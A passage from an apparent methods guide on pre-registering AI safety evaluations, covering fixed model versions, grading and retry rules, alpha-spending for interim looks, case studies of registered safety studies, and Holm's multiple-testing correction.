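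"GPT-4" is too vague a name for the model under test. In the template, Vaccaro asks for the exact version (such as gpt-4-0125-preview), the full text of every prompt, limits on tokens, time and retries, and sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. These entries stop evaluators from switching versions after a poor result or giving one model more room to reason than another. Providers sometimes change a model without changing its name, so Vaccaro also wants access dates and encourages researchers to archive all inputs and outputs. For a model with downloadable weights, the plan can give a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file that changes if even one character of the file changes.

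Evaluators must also specify which prompts they are sampling from and in what order they will use them. Suppose the first 250 prompts in each arm all ask for help with cyberattacks, and retraining cuts harmful responses from 50 to 15. Then z is 4.65, and the evaluation stops at its first look even under the strict O'Brien-Fleming-like boundary. The other 750 prompts in each arm might have produced 50 harmful responses without retraining and 45 with it. In that case, the evaluators would have announced a general improvement after testing only cyberattack prompts, where nearly all of the improvement occurred.

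A random order prevents this unless the evaluators pick the seed that generates it, because they could then try several seeds and keep the one that gives the most favourable order. The plan can instead specify a seed that nobody can know yet, such as the result of a lottery draw on a stated future date.

### Looks, stopping rules and pilots

Thomas and colleagues' template has one entry for sample size, the number of items the model will receive. The plan for a sequential evaluation needs to state the maximum sample size, the prompt counts that trigger each look, alpha, the formula for the spending function, and the software that will apply it. The plan should also specify what happens if an outage or a withdrawn model cuts the run short.

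Futility and harm rules need thresholds too, and the plan must state whether the futility rule is binding. The plan should also name the action to take if results cross the harm threshold, such as withdrawing a filter already in use.

Some decisions have to wait for pilot data, which Vaccaro allows if the plan states the decision rule beforehand. In her example, researchers add 500 tokens of context if pilot accuracy is below 20% and switch to harder items if it is above 90%. A safety team might likewise move to a harder prompt set if the original model almost never responds harmfully. The team should then keep the pilot prompts out of the main test, because it chose the design after seeing how the models answered them.

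Vaccaro's template also requires researchers to disclose how many prompt versions they tried in the pilot, on which models, and whether the results shaped the hypotheses. Readers should know if the registered prompt was the only one of fifteen drafts that produced the expected pattern, though Vaccaro does not treat trying fifteen drafts as misconduct.

### Grading, refusals and retries

The choice of grading rule alone can determine the result. Suppose that, in 1,000 responses each, the original model gives 100 harmful ones and the retrained model gives 60, plus 25 that the grader cannot read. Then z is 3.30 if the unreadable responses are counted as safe, 3.13 if they are excluded, and 1.16 if they are counted as harmful. An evaluator could defend any of these rules, so the plan has to specify one before anyone knows which arm it favours.

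Retries are even riskier. If evaluators rerun only the retrained model's harmful responses because they suspect some were glitches, and half come back safe, retraining that had no effect appears to have cut harmful responses from 100 to 50, with a z of 4.24. Thomas and colleagues allowed one rerun with identical settings before excluding an item, and only when the output did not contain a single valid label. They discarded a model if more than half of its outputs were invalid.

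When another language model does the grading, the plan should fix that model's version, its prompt and the procedure for disputed verdicts. Zhang (2026) used one such procedure in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, which asked models to work out the laws of three unfamiliar "worlds", including one where force produces speed instead of acceleration. A Claude model and a GPT model judged every answer, and a human reviewed the disputes whenever the judges disagreed on more than 25% of a round.

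All three worlds exceeded that threshold. The human sided with the GPT judge in 14 of 17 disputes in the world that followed Aristotle's physics, but with the Claude judge in 10 of 12 in the world with the altered law of force. An evaluator who chose the judge after seeing the verdicts could have given a credible reason for either choice.

The plan must also list every hypothesis that counts towards the same error rate and the correction the evaluators will apply. Without that list, they can run twelve benchmarks, report the four that improved, and correct for only four tests.

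### Who may look, and what happens when the plan fails?

The plan should name who can see interim results, because people who have seen disappointing scores tend to search harder for bugs, which makes their corrections more likely to help the intervention than hurt it. In a small team, one analyst who takes no part in grading or debugging can keep the scores, while a script shows the rest of the team only "continue" or "stop".

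Evaluators need a way to depart openly from a plan that goes wrong. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a study of models that classify unsafe prompts, leaves its frozen plans unchanged, adds corrections beside them as errata, and labels analyses added after the results "post hoc". Two of its plan files still begin with "Draft, not frozen" because deleting the line would have changed the hash.

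Even a registered result may have to be discarded. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a study of how models handle conflicting information, excludes a registered test on two datasets from its evidence because the rule for matching answers later proved too lenient.

A plan that foresees a second round should divide alpha between the two. In two of the three worlds, Zhang completed a registered round, added a paragraph to the prompt asking the models for a compact and well-organised set of rules, and registered a second round. More answers passed in the second round, which supplied the headline results. Both rounds are in the public record, but disclosure does not settle how much weight a revised test deserves. If a safety team tested a useless intervention in two independent rounds, each at the 2.5% level, and led with the better result, it would have a 4.9% chance of a false headline.

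### A specimen plan

The plan below covers the retraining example. A real one would attach the prompts, code and grading instructions.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Main claim | Retraining lowers the share of harmful responses; null $p_0 - p_1 \le 0$; one-sided alpha 0.025 |
| Models | Original and retrained weights, each with its hash; same system prompt, temperature and token limit |
| Prompts | Separate random draws for each arm from a named version of the pool; one response per prompt; seed from a lottery draw the day after registration |
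| Sample and looks | At most 1,000 prompts per arm; looks at 250, 500, 750 and 1,000 |
| Success boundary | $\alpha(t) = 2 - 2\Phi(2.2414/\sqrt{t})$, giving 4.33, 2.96, 2.36 and 2.01 |
| Futility | Team may stop if z is below 0.28 at 500 prompts; non-binding |
| Harm | Separate alpha of 0.025 with Pocock-like spending; stop and investigate at −2.37, −2.37, −2.36 or −2.35 |
| Grading | Named judge version and prompt; judge does not know which model responded; refusals and empty responses count as safe; a human, equally unaware, grades whatever the judge cannot |
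| Retries | One, after a connection error only; after a second error, the next prompt in the order |
| Second claim | Refusals of harmless requests rise by less than 3 points; 1,000 requests per arm, run in full; one test at 0.025, only if the main claim succeeds |
| Interim access | One analyst sees scores; everyone else sees "continue" or "stop" |
| Pilot | 200 prompts, since removed from the pool; six drafts of the judge prompt, all attached |
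| Deviations | Dated amendment stating the reason and who had seen results; report the planned analysis as well |

If an interim look moves for a reason unrelated to the results, the team uses the formula to set the boundaries instead of using the listed ones. The second claim has its own fixed sample, so stopping early on harmful prompts does not change when the team tests that claim.

### Proving that the plan came first

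A public registry such as OSF Registries or AsPredicted stores a plan with a date that the evaluators cannot alter. A hash proves that a file has not changed since someone computed the hash, but not when they computed it.

*ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark of how models' personas drift during long coding sessions, includes hashes for 15 planning documents but acknowledges that the evidence for their timing is the dates written in them, not the hashes. The record for *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) says the plan was frozen at 09:16:03 on 26 October 2026, but only in a private repository, with no independent timestamp. For a similar reason, *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) does not use the word "preregistration" for plans that were never submitted to a public registry.

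Posting the hash to a registry shows that the plan existed by that date. This suits safety evaluations, whose plans may include prompts too dangerous to publish, because an auditor can later check the confidential file against the public hash. The registry entry should still state the hypothesis, outcome and looks in plain words, because otherwise a team could post twenty hashes and reveal only the file that matched its results.

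Software can also enforce a plan during the run. The code for *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* will not start the main study unless the plan is frozen and its hash matches. In Zhang's system, each plan carries its hash in its header and has a tag in the version-control system Git. Whenever someone saves a new version to the project, an automatic check recomputes the hash and rejects the change if the result differs from the hash in the header. After every request to a model, the program aborts if the name of the model that answered differs from the one on record.

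These checks catch silent edits and unannounced model changes. They are weaker evidence about timing, because the owner of a Git repository can rewrite its history and dates before publishing it. They also don't improve the plan's contents. Zhang calls pre-registration "a floor and not a ceiling", because a locked plan does not stop an automated judge from citing evidence that doesn't exist. In one world, the GPT judge flagged words as forbidden when they were not in the answer or not on the list of forbidden words.

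### Is registration worthwhile when a run costs a dollar?

Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, use language models as stand-ins for people in economic experiments. Vaccaro quotes them on registering experiments when a run costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds: "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". They argue that the high cost of human research already discourages researchers from trying one version after another.

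Vaccaro draws the opposite conclusion, that something else must limit the search if cost no longer does. She points to meta-analyses, which researchers can rerun at almost no cost. Registering them is now widely endorsed because their results depend so much on which studies they include.

The disagreement is partly about purpose. Horton and colleagues mainly want simulations to suggest ideas that researchers will later test on people, so a false lead wastes some effort but does no further harm. When a developer cites an evaluation as grounds for releasing a model, there may be no later test, so registration matters much more. Exploratory runs don't need to be registered if the evaluators label them as exploratory.

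In the February 2026 version of their paper, Horton and colleagues propose two remedies for "prompt hacking", which are repeating the experiment with many variations of the prompt and publishing the code. They followed their own advice in a study of whether people think it fair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. They translated the question into ten languages and had a model write ten alternative scenarios, plus ten more intended to produce different answers.

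Those checks are useful, particularly the hostile ones, but someone still chooses which variations to run and report. Published code also leaves out part of the record, because it lets others reproduce the final experiment but doesn't show which prompts, models and settings the researchers tried and dropped. A sceptic could in principle rerun the alternatives, but Vaccaro doubts that reviewers will, given their deadlines and the cost of model access. He thinks the burden should fall on the researchers, who know what they tried.

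Another objection is that any single registered specification is arbitrary. If anchoring can appear or vanish with the wording of a prompt, a careful test of one wording reveals little about the others. Vaccaro accepts this and suggests registering a whole set of models, prompts and settings, together with the rule for combining the results. The rule matters a lot for a safety intervention, because an average over ten system prompts can show an improvement even if the intervention fails badly under one of them. A developer who expects attackers to search for the weak spot should therefore register the worst case instead of the average.

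#### Plans written after secret runs

The hardest objection to answer is that evaluators can run the whole study in private, find a version that works, and then register that version. Vaccaro relies on researchers disclosing their pilot, and concedes that dishonest ones can lie about it. Sharing outputs and code makes lying riskier.

A secret run does more damage if the registered test reuses its data. Suppose a team privately tries 20 useless system prompts. If the comparisons are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes the 1.96 threshold. If the team registers the winner and repeats the test on the same harmful prompts at temperature zero, it will get nearly the same responses, which will almost certainly appear to confirm the result. On freshly drawn prompts, the winner has only a 2.5% chance of passing again. The lottery seed in the specimen plan helps because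 the team cannot know the sample in advance, but if the pool is small, the sample will still contain many of the same prompts.

As a stronger safeguard, Thomas and colleagues propose registering the plan and running the test on the first eligible model released afterwards. The plan defines eligibility precisely enough for an outsider to apply it. Nobody can tune an experiment on a model that is not yet available, and the median wait in their data was only about ten days.

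They tried this with 20 models, 11 prompt configurations and two tasks in which any apparent effect was false. In one, models had to spot AI-written text among 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, models judged whether people had eaten fewer calories on the second of two ordinary days. When a configuration produced a false effect with one model, the effect disappeared with the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diets. In their registered run on Grok 4.20, which was released six days after they filed the plan, 6 of 7 false effects disappeared.

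The diet result is less impressive than it looks. Thomas and colleagues counted a false effect whenever a model chose the second day in at least 53% of about 100 pairs. Random guessing reaches that threshold about 31% of the time, so about 69% of false effects that arose by chance would vanish on any independent retry, close to the 73% they observed. The new model also needs a controlled test, since about a quarter of the false effects survived. Waiting for a newer model is not enough either, because in four of the six models released after registration, at least one configuration could still produce a false effect.

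Evaluators can apply this protocol to an output filter or a system prompt, which they can move to the next model unchanged, but not to a retrained model, because the retraining is part of the model they want to test. For a retrained model, the closest substitute is to use fresh prompts.

A team could still register many plans privately and publish only the one that succeeds. AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate submissions, and OSF makes registrations public after an embargo. Neither measure stops a team from spreading its plans across several registries, so Thomas and colleagues suggest a single public registry for all analyses that use language models.

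## What happened when AI safety studies were pre-registered?

Few AI safety studies have a registered plan. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) calls pre-registration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation, but gives no count. The study itself was pre-registered, and it lists every departure from its plan.

### Small effects that were significant and negligible

Gringras, a physician, wanted to know whether safety scores still hold when a model runs inside a scaffold, a program that calls the model several times and combines its answers. He tested six models from six companies, each with a direct call and with three scaffolds:

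- ReAct lets the model reason and use simple tools, such as a calculator, before it answers.
- The multi-agent scaffold has a second copy of the model criticise the first answer.
- Map-reduce has the model split the question into parts, answer each part separately and merge the results.

Four benchmarks measured social bias, truthfulness, refusals, and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user has expressed).

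Before collecting data, Gringras registered his hypotheses, the statistical model, the scoring rules and an equivalence margin of ±2 percentage points, which he considered the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. After exclusions, he analysed 60,112 responses.

| Configuration | Safe responses | Change from direct call (95% interval) | Equivalent within ±2 points |
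|---|---|---|---|
| Direct call | 75.9% | | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 (−1.2 to −0.2) | Yes |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | −0.8 (−1.5 to −0.2) | Yes |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 (−8.1 to −6.4) | No |

ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold both differed significantly from a direct call, even after a correction for three comparisons, and both also passed the equivalence test. These results are compatible because, with about 15,000 responses per configuration, a test can detect differences too small to matter. Neither scaffold would have passed the equivalence test with a margin of 1 point, but the registration shows that Gringras did not widen the margin to fit the results.

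The pooled figures average over larger effects that partly cancel out. The multi-agent scaffold lowered the bias score by 7.6 points and raised the truthfulness score by 4.1. Only four of the 12 comparisons on individual benchmarks met the equivalence standard. Map-reduce changed the average sycophancy score by only 0.4 points, but Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8, so the average is of very little use to a developer who plans to deploy one of those models.

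### What the list of deviations reveals

Gringras marks four of the nine entries in the deviation table as resolved, meaning that the final version follows the plan. The most important of the four is about how refusals were graded. The plan called for a language model as judge, but an earlier version of the study searched responses for keywords. When Gringras switched to the planned judge, an apparent 14.2-point change in how DeepSeek handled borderline requests became a 3.6-point change in the opposite direction. Keyword scoring would have created, reversed or overstated four of his five exploratory findings. Without a plan, readers could not have known which grader he had meant to use.

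Among the other five departures, Gringras replaced the registered estimator, a mixed model with a separate baseline for each test item, with a logistic regression that adjusts its standard errors for repeated use of the same items. He has no saved diagnostics for the registered model, so readers cannot compare the two. He also restricted the main analysis to short prompts. He had planned to repeat the analysis under 1,000 to 2,000 combinations of analytic choices, but ran 18 in the main set and 384 in an exploratory set. Map-reduce significantly lowered safety in all 18 of the main analyses.

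He also added a sixth model, Mistral Large 2, before seeing which results belonged to which configuration. Averaging his results for only the five registered models gives a drop of about a quarter of a point under ReAct and a similar drop under the multi-agent scaffold, so much of these two small effects comes from Mistral. The map-reduce drop stays at about 7.5 points without it. The evidence for equivalence and for a large map-reduce effect is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the other two scaffolds do slight harm.

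A configuration error casts further doubt on the ReAct result. The plan allowed 2,048 output tokens (word fragments) under a scaffold, but the software cut responses off at 1,024. Gringras excluded 625 empty responses, 519 of which had reached the limit. He counted unreadable multiple-choice answers as unsafe, and Gemini 3 Pro gave more of these under ReAct. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, Gemini's score fell by 1.6 points with unreadable answers included and rose by 0.6 without them. When he left Gemini out, the overall ReAct effect shrank to −0.4 points and was no longer significant.

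#### A benchmark that measured something else

Another problem appears outside the deviation table. The registered "sycophancy" benchmark turned out to contain factual questions about AI, such as whether the model uses self-attention, a standard component of language models. Gringras kept these 500 questions as a control, added 500 that test sycophancy, and recorded the change in an addendum to the registration. Map-reduce changed the average score by −0.8 points on the factual questions and +0.4 on the new ones, so the main result, the pooled drop, would have been about 7.3 points with either set.

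Registration also preserved his wrong predictions. He had expected scaffolds to leave truthfulness unchanged and chose the truthfulness benchmark as a control, but map-reduce lowered scores on it by 19.3 points, the largest drop on any benchmark. He confirmed only one of his four predictions about particular benchmarks, that the multi-agent scaffold would reduce sycophancy. Without a registered plan, an author could have presented the truthfulness result as the effect he was looking for.

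A second registration, for a follow-up on how review instructions affect scores, was followed less closely. It specified test items that did not overlap with the main study, but all 600 items came from the main study, and Gringras did not run the registered tests. He therefore presents the 14,400 follow-up results as descriptive.

### A change in safety or in the question?

The map-reduce result suggested that the scaffold might have changed the test itself. Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, and when map-reduce splits a question into parts, the parts usually omit the answer options. Gringras traced 150 runs and found the options in 75 of the original questions, but in at most five of the inputs at any stage where the model answered a part.

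He then compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same 220 items on five models. He had frozen this design before collecting data but had not registered it, so he labels the experiment exploratory.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (share not sycophantic) | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
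| Social bias (share unbiased) | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The format changed scores by about 5 to 20 points. Grading may explain part of this, because software matched the multiple-choice answers to a key while a language model judged the open-ended ones. A more direct test restored the answer options to every part of the map-reduce prompt. This recovered 40% to 91% of the lost score in four models, but none of Llama 4's 7.5-point loss.

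The registered result is sound as a measurement, since anyone who runs these benchmarks through this scaffold should see a similar drop, but it is weaker evidence that the models behaved less safely. Evaluators of a safety intervention face the same risk if a filter or system prompt changes the question's format, so their plan should specify both the format they send and the format the model sees.

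### Hypotheses registered halfway through

The timing of a registration matters as much as its content. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026), named after the term for harm caused by medical treatment, reports four studies of whether safety instructions can backfire in groups of models. In each simulation, ten language model agents played residents of a facility through 15 turns of escalating coercion. Some or all of them were told to refuse harmful demands and protect vulnerable people.

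Software counted utterances that contained private thoughts, sexual content or protective language. Fukui standardised the three rates and combined them into two scores:

$$\text{pathology} = z_{\text{private}} + z_{\text{sexual}} - z_{\text{protective}}$$

$$\text{dissociation} = z_{\text{private}} + z_{\text{protective}} - z_{\text{sexual}}$$

The abstract describes all four studies as preregistered, but the methods section states that the first was exploratory. That study of 150 simulations produced the most striking claim, that giving all ten agents the instruction lowered pathology in English by 1.84 standard deviations and raised it in Japanese by 0.77 (p = 0.038). Nobody had predicted the reversal, and none of the four hypotheses from a pilot held up.

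The second study extended the test to 16 languages. Fukui planned 480 simulations for the first stage, in which either none or all of the agents had the instruction. Fukui analysed these, registered four hypotheses at 12:30 on 21 February 2026, and began the second stage 17 minutes later. The plan for this stage was 720 more simulations, with three, five or seven instructed agents.

The main hypothesis was that dissociation rises with the share of instructed agents. The test strongly supported it (p < 0.0001), and dissociation rose in 15 of the 16 languages. But the test pooled both stages, and most of the information came from the first. The information about a slope depends on how far the shares lie from their average of 0.5:

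$$\text{Stage 1: } 480 \times 0.5^2 = 120 \qquad \text{Stage 2: } 480 \times 0.2^2 + 240 \times 0^2 = 19.2$$

About 86% of the information existed before Fukui registered the hypothesis. If the first stage had produced a z of 3 by chance, the pooled z would still have exceeded 1.96 about 99% of the time, compared with 2.5% for new data alone.

Chance is still a poor explanation for a rise in 15 of 16 languages. The greater problem is that the dissociation score rises when agents use more protective language and less sexual language, which is roughly what they were instructed to do. An instruction that worked perfectly would therefore also raise the score, and pre-registering the formula does not solve this.

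#### Groups sorted by their own results

Fukui also divided the languages into eight where pathology had risen in the first stage and eight where it had fallen. The first-stage changes in the two groups did not overlap, which Fukui reports as a significant separation (p < 0.001). Sorting the languages by the sign of their change guarantees this separation, even if the instruction has no effect in any language.

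The registered test was better because it compared the groups' responses across all shares of instructed agents, and it found a difference (p = 0.0003). This result is independent evidence only to the extent that it relies on second-stage data. Even if the result is fully accepted, it shows that the instruction reduced pathology in one group and had no significant effect in the other, which does not confirm that the instruction backfires in eight languages.

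Another hypothesis was that dissociation would have a correlation above 0.3 with a measure of how readily a culture accepts unequal power. Fukui chose this measure after it showed a correlation of 0.56 in the first stage. The final correlation was 0.47 (p = 0.064), and Fukui counts the hypothesis as supported because it met the registered criterion. That criterion was time-stamped but lenient, since with 16 languages, unrelated measures would pass it about 13% of the time, even on fresh data.

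#### Predictions that failed

Fukui registered the third study before collecting any data. It tested whether telling agents to address each other by name would lower pathology in Japanese. Pathology was 0.33 standard deviations higher, with an interval from −0.41 to 1.16, so the result established neither benefit nor harm. Fukui still calls the evidence of harm "unequivocal". That conclusion rests largely on a rise in dissociation that Fukui had not hypothesized, and on a comparison between agents (p = 0.054) from a phase labelled exploratory. Because the study was registered, readers can easily separate these findings from the planned test.

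The fourth study repeated the English and Japanese comparison on two other models. Fukui updated the plan twice to replace one of them, first because the provider withdrew it and then because its replacement failed a pilot check. The check required the safety instruction to increase protective language by at least 20%. The final choice, Qwen3-Next-80B, passed in the pilot, but both it and GPT-4o-mini failed the check in the main study. Fukui reports these failures and keeps the results.

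| Claim | When Fukui fixed the hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction helps in English and backfires in Japanese | After the data | Seen in Llama 3.3 70B |
| Dissociation rises with the share of instructed agents | After the first of two stages | Supported, mostly by data already seen |
| Addressing people by name lowers pathology in Japanese | Before the data | Not supported |
| The English benefit appears in other models | Before the data, with two model changes | Same direction in both, significant in one |
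| The Japanese backfire appears in other models | Before the data, with two model changes | No increase in either |

The most striking claim therefore failed its only registered test on other models. Each comparison had about 72% power to detect an effect as large as the original, so if the effect were real and that large, both would miss it about 8% of the time. Both estimates also pointed slightly towards a benefit. The evidence for the English benefit is stronger.

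### A plan for a model that did not exist

As Fukui's 17-minute gap shows, a time stamp proves only that a document existed before the reported run. Its author may already have had relevant results. Thomas and colleagues avoided this problem by filing a plan on 25 March 2026 that applied to the next eligible model to be released. Because the release date is public and set by someone else, anyone can verify that the plan came first.

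The 11 configurations were the kinds of changes a researcher might make while searching for a result. Six differed in their prompts: a plain one, one with detailed instructions, one with worked examples, one that asked for evidence in favour of the desired answer, one with suggestive wording, and one that called the method promising and gave rules for unclear cases. Two used the plain prompt with different sampling settings, one far more random. The last three sent ten items at once, one under the plain sampling settings and one under each of the altered settings.

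The researchers set a 53% threshold for the food diaries and a 3% threshold for the peer reviews, so a model showed a false effect on the reviews if it labelled at least 3% of them as AI-generated. GPT 5.4, the last model released before registration, had produced one false effect with the reviews and six with the diaries. Only one of these also appeared on Grok 4.20, in the highly random setting on the diaries.

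Grok 4.20 also produced four false effects that GPT 5.4 had not. In one of them, worked examples raised the diary result from 51% to 58%. A researcher who chose a configuration after the release could have picked from five false effects.

The study also departed slightly from its plan. The seven false effects in the headline comparison came from GPT 5.4, which was released shortly before registration and was not among the pilot models the plan listed. This did not make the result look better, because GPT 5.3 Chat, the previous model, had produced five false effects, and all five disappeared on Grok 4.20.

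Thomas and colleagues also considered a researcher who tries to exploit the rules. In their data on past releases, at least 60% of false effects disappeared even when the researcher registered the most promising configuration, and at least 50% disappeared when all the models came from one provider. The single-provider figures are based on few cases.

To test whether the safeguard also removed real effects, the researchers resampled the diaries to create true differences of known size. A run on the next model detected these differences about as often as a repeat run on the same model, and the intervals overlapped at every size. But the researchers set no margin for an acceptable loss of power, so the comparison does not rule one out.

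Using an unreleased model doesn't protect against people who already have access to it, and in safety work a developer's own evaluators usually test a model before its release. Researchers can also already be familiar with the test items. Thomas and colleagues used the same 100 reviews and 100 diary pairs throughout, so an oddity in those items could produce the same false effect on every model.

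### Registered plans without alpha-spending

None of these three pre-registered studies used alpha-spending. Gringras reports one final analysis and no interim looks. Thomas and colleagues ran their main test on one model and treated five later models as exploratory follow-ups.

Fukui's 16-language study would have suited alpha-spending because it already had an interim look, at an information fraction of about 0.86. If Fukui had registered the main hypothesis before the first stage, with O'Brien-Fleming-like spending and a one-sided alpha of 0.025, the boundaries would have been about 2.15 at that look and 2.04 at the end, slightly above the 1.96 required for a single analysis. The reported test statistic of 7.61 is far above both boundaries. All of the data could then have counted towards a confirmatory test.

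## How does Holm's correction limit false claims across several tests?

Gringras analysed his data only once, but he compared three scaffolds with a direct call. This gave him three chances to mistake luck for an effect, and a safety evaluation with a dozen benchmarks gives many more. The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of rejecting at least one true null hypothesis in a family, which is a set of tests that share one limit on false claims.

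If an intervention has no effect on any of $m$ benchmarks and the tests are independent, each with a false-positive rate of $\alpha$, then

$$\text{FWER} = 1 - (1-\alpha)^m.$$

With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the FWER is 64%. If the tests share data, as they do when evaluators score the same responses for several kinds of harm, false positives tend to occur together and the FWER is usually lower.

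### Bonferroni's threshold and Holm's

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which tests each of $m$ hypotheses at $\alpha/m$. The separate error probabilities then add up to at most alpha, as they do when alpha is divided among looks. With 20 tests and a total of 5%, the threshold is 0.0025. Evaluators who know that the tests are independent can raise it only to 0.00256. *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* (2024) explains that independent rare events almost never coincide, so adding up their probabilities overcounts very little.

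Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, found a way to reject more hypotheses with the same guarantee. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)} \le \dots \le p_{(m)}$, and compare the $i$-th smallest with

$$\frac{\alpha}{m-i+1}.$$

Reject each null hypothesis whose p-value is at or below its threshold. At the first failure, stop and reject nothing further.

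Suppose evaluators test a retrained model on four benchmarks, with a one-sided alpha of 0.025 for the whole family.

| Benchmark | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 0.001 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 |
| Fraud | 0.007 | 0.00625 | 0.00833 |
| Weapons | 0.012 | 0.00625 | 0.0125 |
| Self-harm | 0.030 | 0.00625 | 0.025 |

Bonferroni lets the evaluators claim an improvement only on cyberattacks, while Holm also lets them claim one on fraud and weapons. If the p-value for fraud had been 0.009, Holm's procedure would have stopped there, and the evaluators could not have claimed the weapons result even though its p-value of 0.012 is below the threshold of 0.0125.

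A variant by Yosef Hochberg starts from the largest p-value and would have allowed both claims. But FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) warns that Hochberg's procedure can exceed the permitted error rate when tests are negatively correlated. A short proof shows that Holm's procedure stays within that rate even then.

### Why dependence does not matter

Suppose $m_0$ of the $m$ null hypotheses are true. The probability that at least one of these has a p-value at or below $\alpha/m_0$ is at most $m_0 \times \alpha/m_0 = \alpha$, however the tests are related. Otherwise, all the true nulls have p-values above $\alpha/m_0$.

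The first true null that Holm's procedure can reach is the one with the smallest p-value. Only the $m - m_0$ false nulls can come before it, so at least $m_0$ hypotheses remain at that step and the threshold is at most $\alpha/m_0$. If the p-value is above $\alpha/m_0$, the procedure stops there or earlier without rejecting any true null. A false rejection therefore requires at least one of the $m_0$ true nulls to have a p-value of at most $\alpha/m_0$, and the probability of that is at most $\alpha$.

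Holm's thresholds are never below $\alpha/m$, so his procedure rejects every hypothesis that Bonferroni rejects. Its gain over Bonferroni is largest when some effects are obvious. Holm gives an example with ten tests and a family-wise error rate of 5%, in which four effects are absent, four are very large and two are moderate. Bonferroni detects both moderate effects with probability 0.439, and Holm's procedure does so with probability 0.565.

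Evaluators can also use weights to favour the claims that matter most. If the cyberattack benchmark has a weight of 2 and the other three benchmarks each have a weight of 1, the cyberattack benchmark starts with two fifths of alpha, or 0.01. Once the evaluators reject its null hypothesis, its share passes to the others.

Holm's correction ignores the correlation between tests, so it can require stronger evidence than a method that uses it. When Holm compared nine treatments with a single control group, his procedure required a test statistic of 2.71 for the strongest result, while a procedure that used the known correlation required 2.54. Holm's method also does not produce narrower confidence intervals than Bonferroni's. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, prefer Bonferroni for experiments at the streaming company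 Spotify partly because its intervals are easier to explain.

### A shortcut for closed testing

Holm's procedure is a special case of closed testing, which Ruth Marcus, Eric Peritz and K. Ruben Gabriel introduced in 1976. In closed testing, researchers take every possible group of null hypotheses and test, at level $\alpha$, whether all the nulls in the group could be true. They reject an individual null only if they reject every group that contains it.

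This controls the FWER because one of those groups consists of exactly the true nulls. To reject any true null, the procedure must first reject that group, which happens with probability at most $\alpha$.

Hommel (1988) points out that using a Bonferroni test for each group of hypotheses leads directly to Holm's procedure. With three hypotheses ordered from smallest to largest p-value, the strictest test for the first is the group of all three, which requires $p_{(1)} \le \alpha/3$. A p-value that small is also enough to reject every other group containing the first hypothesis. The second hypothesis then has to be tested only in groups without the first. The largest of these contains two hypotheses, so the threshold is $\alpha/2$. The third then has to be tested only by itself, at a threshold of $\alpha$.

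The shortcut is necessary for large families because $m$ hypotheses form $2^m - 1$ groups. *Too Many, Too Improbable* (2021) counts about $2 \times 10^{90}$ groups for 300 hypotheses, but Holm's procedure needs at most 300 comparisons. According to *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values* (2025), any procedure that controls the FWER and cannot be improved is a closed test. Other closed tests can be more powerful than Holm's if evaluators know how their tests are related.

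### The three scaffold comparisons

Gringras reports adjusted p-values, which readers can compare directly with 0.05. An adjusted p-value is the smallest family-wise alpha at which the procedure would reject that hypothesis. For Holm's procedure, it is

$$\tilde p_{(i)} = \max_{j \le i}\ \min\bigl(1,\ (m-j+1)\,p_{(j)}\bigr).$$

| Comparison with direct call | Raw p-value | Multiplier | Adjusted p-value |
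|---|---|---|---|
| Map-reduce | below 0.001 | 3 | below 0.001 |
| ReAct | 0.009 | 2 | 0.017 |
| Multi-agent | 0.010 | 1 | 0.017 |

Doubling 0.009 gives 0.018, but Gringras multiplied before rounding. A raw value of 0.0086, for example, rounds to 0.009, but its double, 0.0172, rounds to 0.017.

Multiplying the multi-agent p-value by 1 leaves it at 0.010, but Holm's procedure tests that comparison only if the ReAct comparison is significant. At a family-wise alpha of 0.012, the ReAct comparison would not be significant and testing would stop, so the multi-agent comparison could not be significant either. The formula therefore raises the multi-agent adjusted p-value to match ReAct's. Holm's guarantee holds even though the three comparisons are not independent, since they all use the same direct-call responses.

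The correction covers three comparisons on one dataset and does little to show how the results would change with different models. When Gringras left out Claude Opus 4.6, which he had used to build the evaluation software, the adjusted p-values rose to 0.159 for ReAct and 0.086 for the multi-agent scaffold. The map-reduce result remained highly significant.

### Who decides what belongs in the family?

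Gringras could have defined a larger family by adding the 12 comparisons on individual benchmarks to the three pooled ones. Seven of the 12 showed clear differences, and adding those would have changed little because Holm's procedure rejects them early. The other five did not, and adding them would have raised ReAct's multiplier from 2 to 7. Its adjusted p-value would then have been about 0.06, and neither of the two small effects would have been significant.

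Splitting a family has the opposite effect. A developer who treats each of 20 benchmarks as its own family makes no correction and faces the 64% risk again.

In drug trials, companies have to specify their families of tests before they see the results. The FDA wants one error limit to cover both primary outcomes, which establish that a drug works, and secondary outcomes, which may show further benefits. Exploratory outcomes need no correction because companies generally do not use them to support conclusions. AI developers usually choose their own families, so a registered list is the main protection against redrawing them later. A sensible family contains every test that could, on its own, lead the developer to announce that the intervention works.

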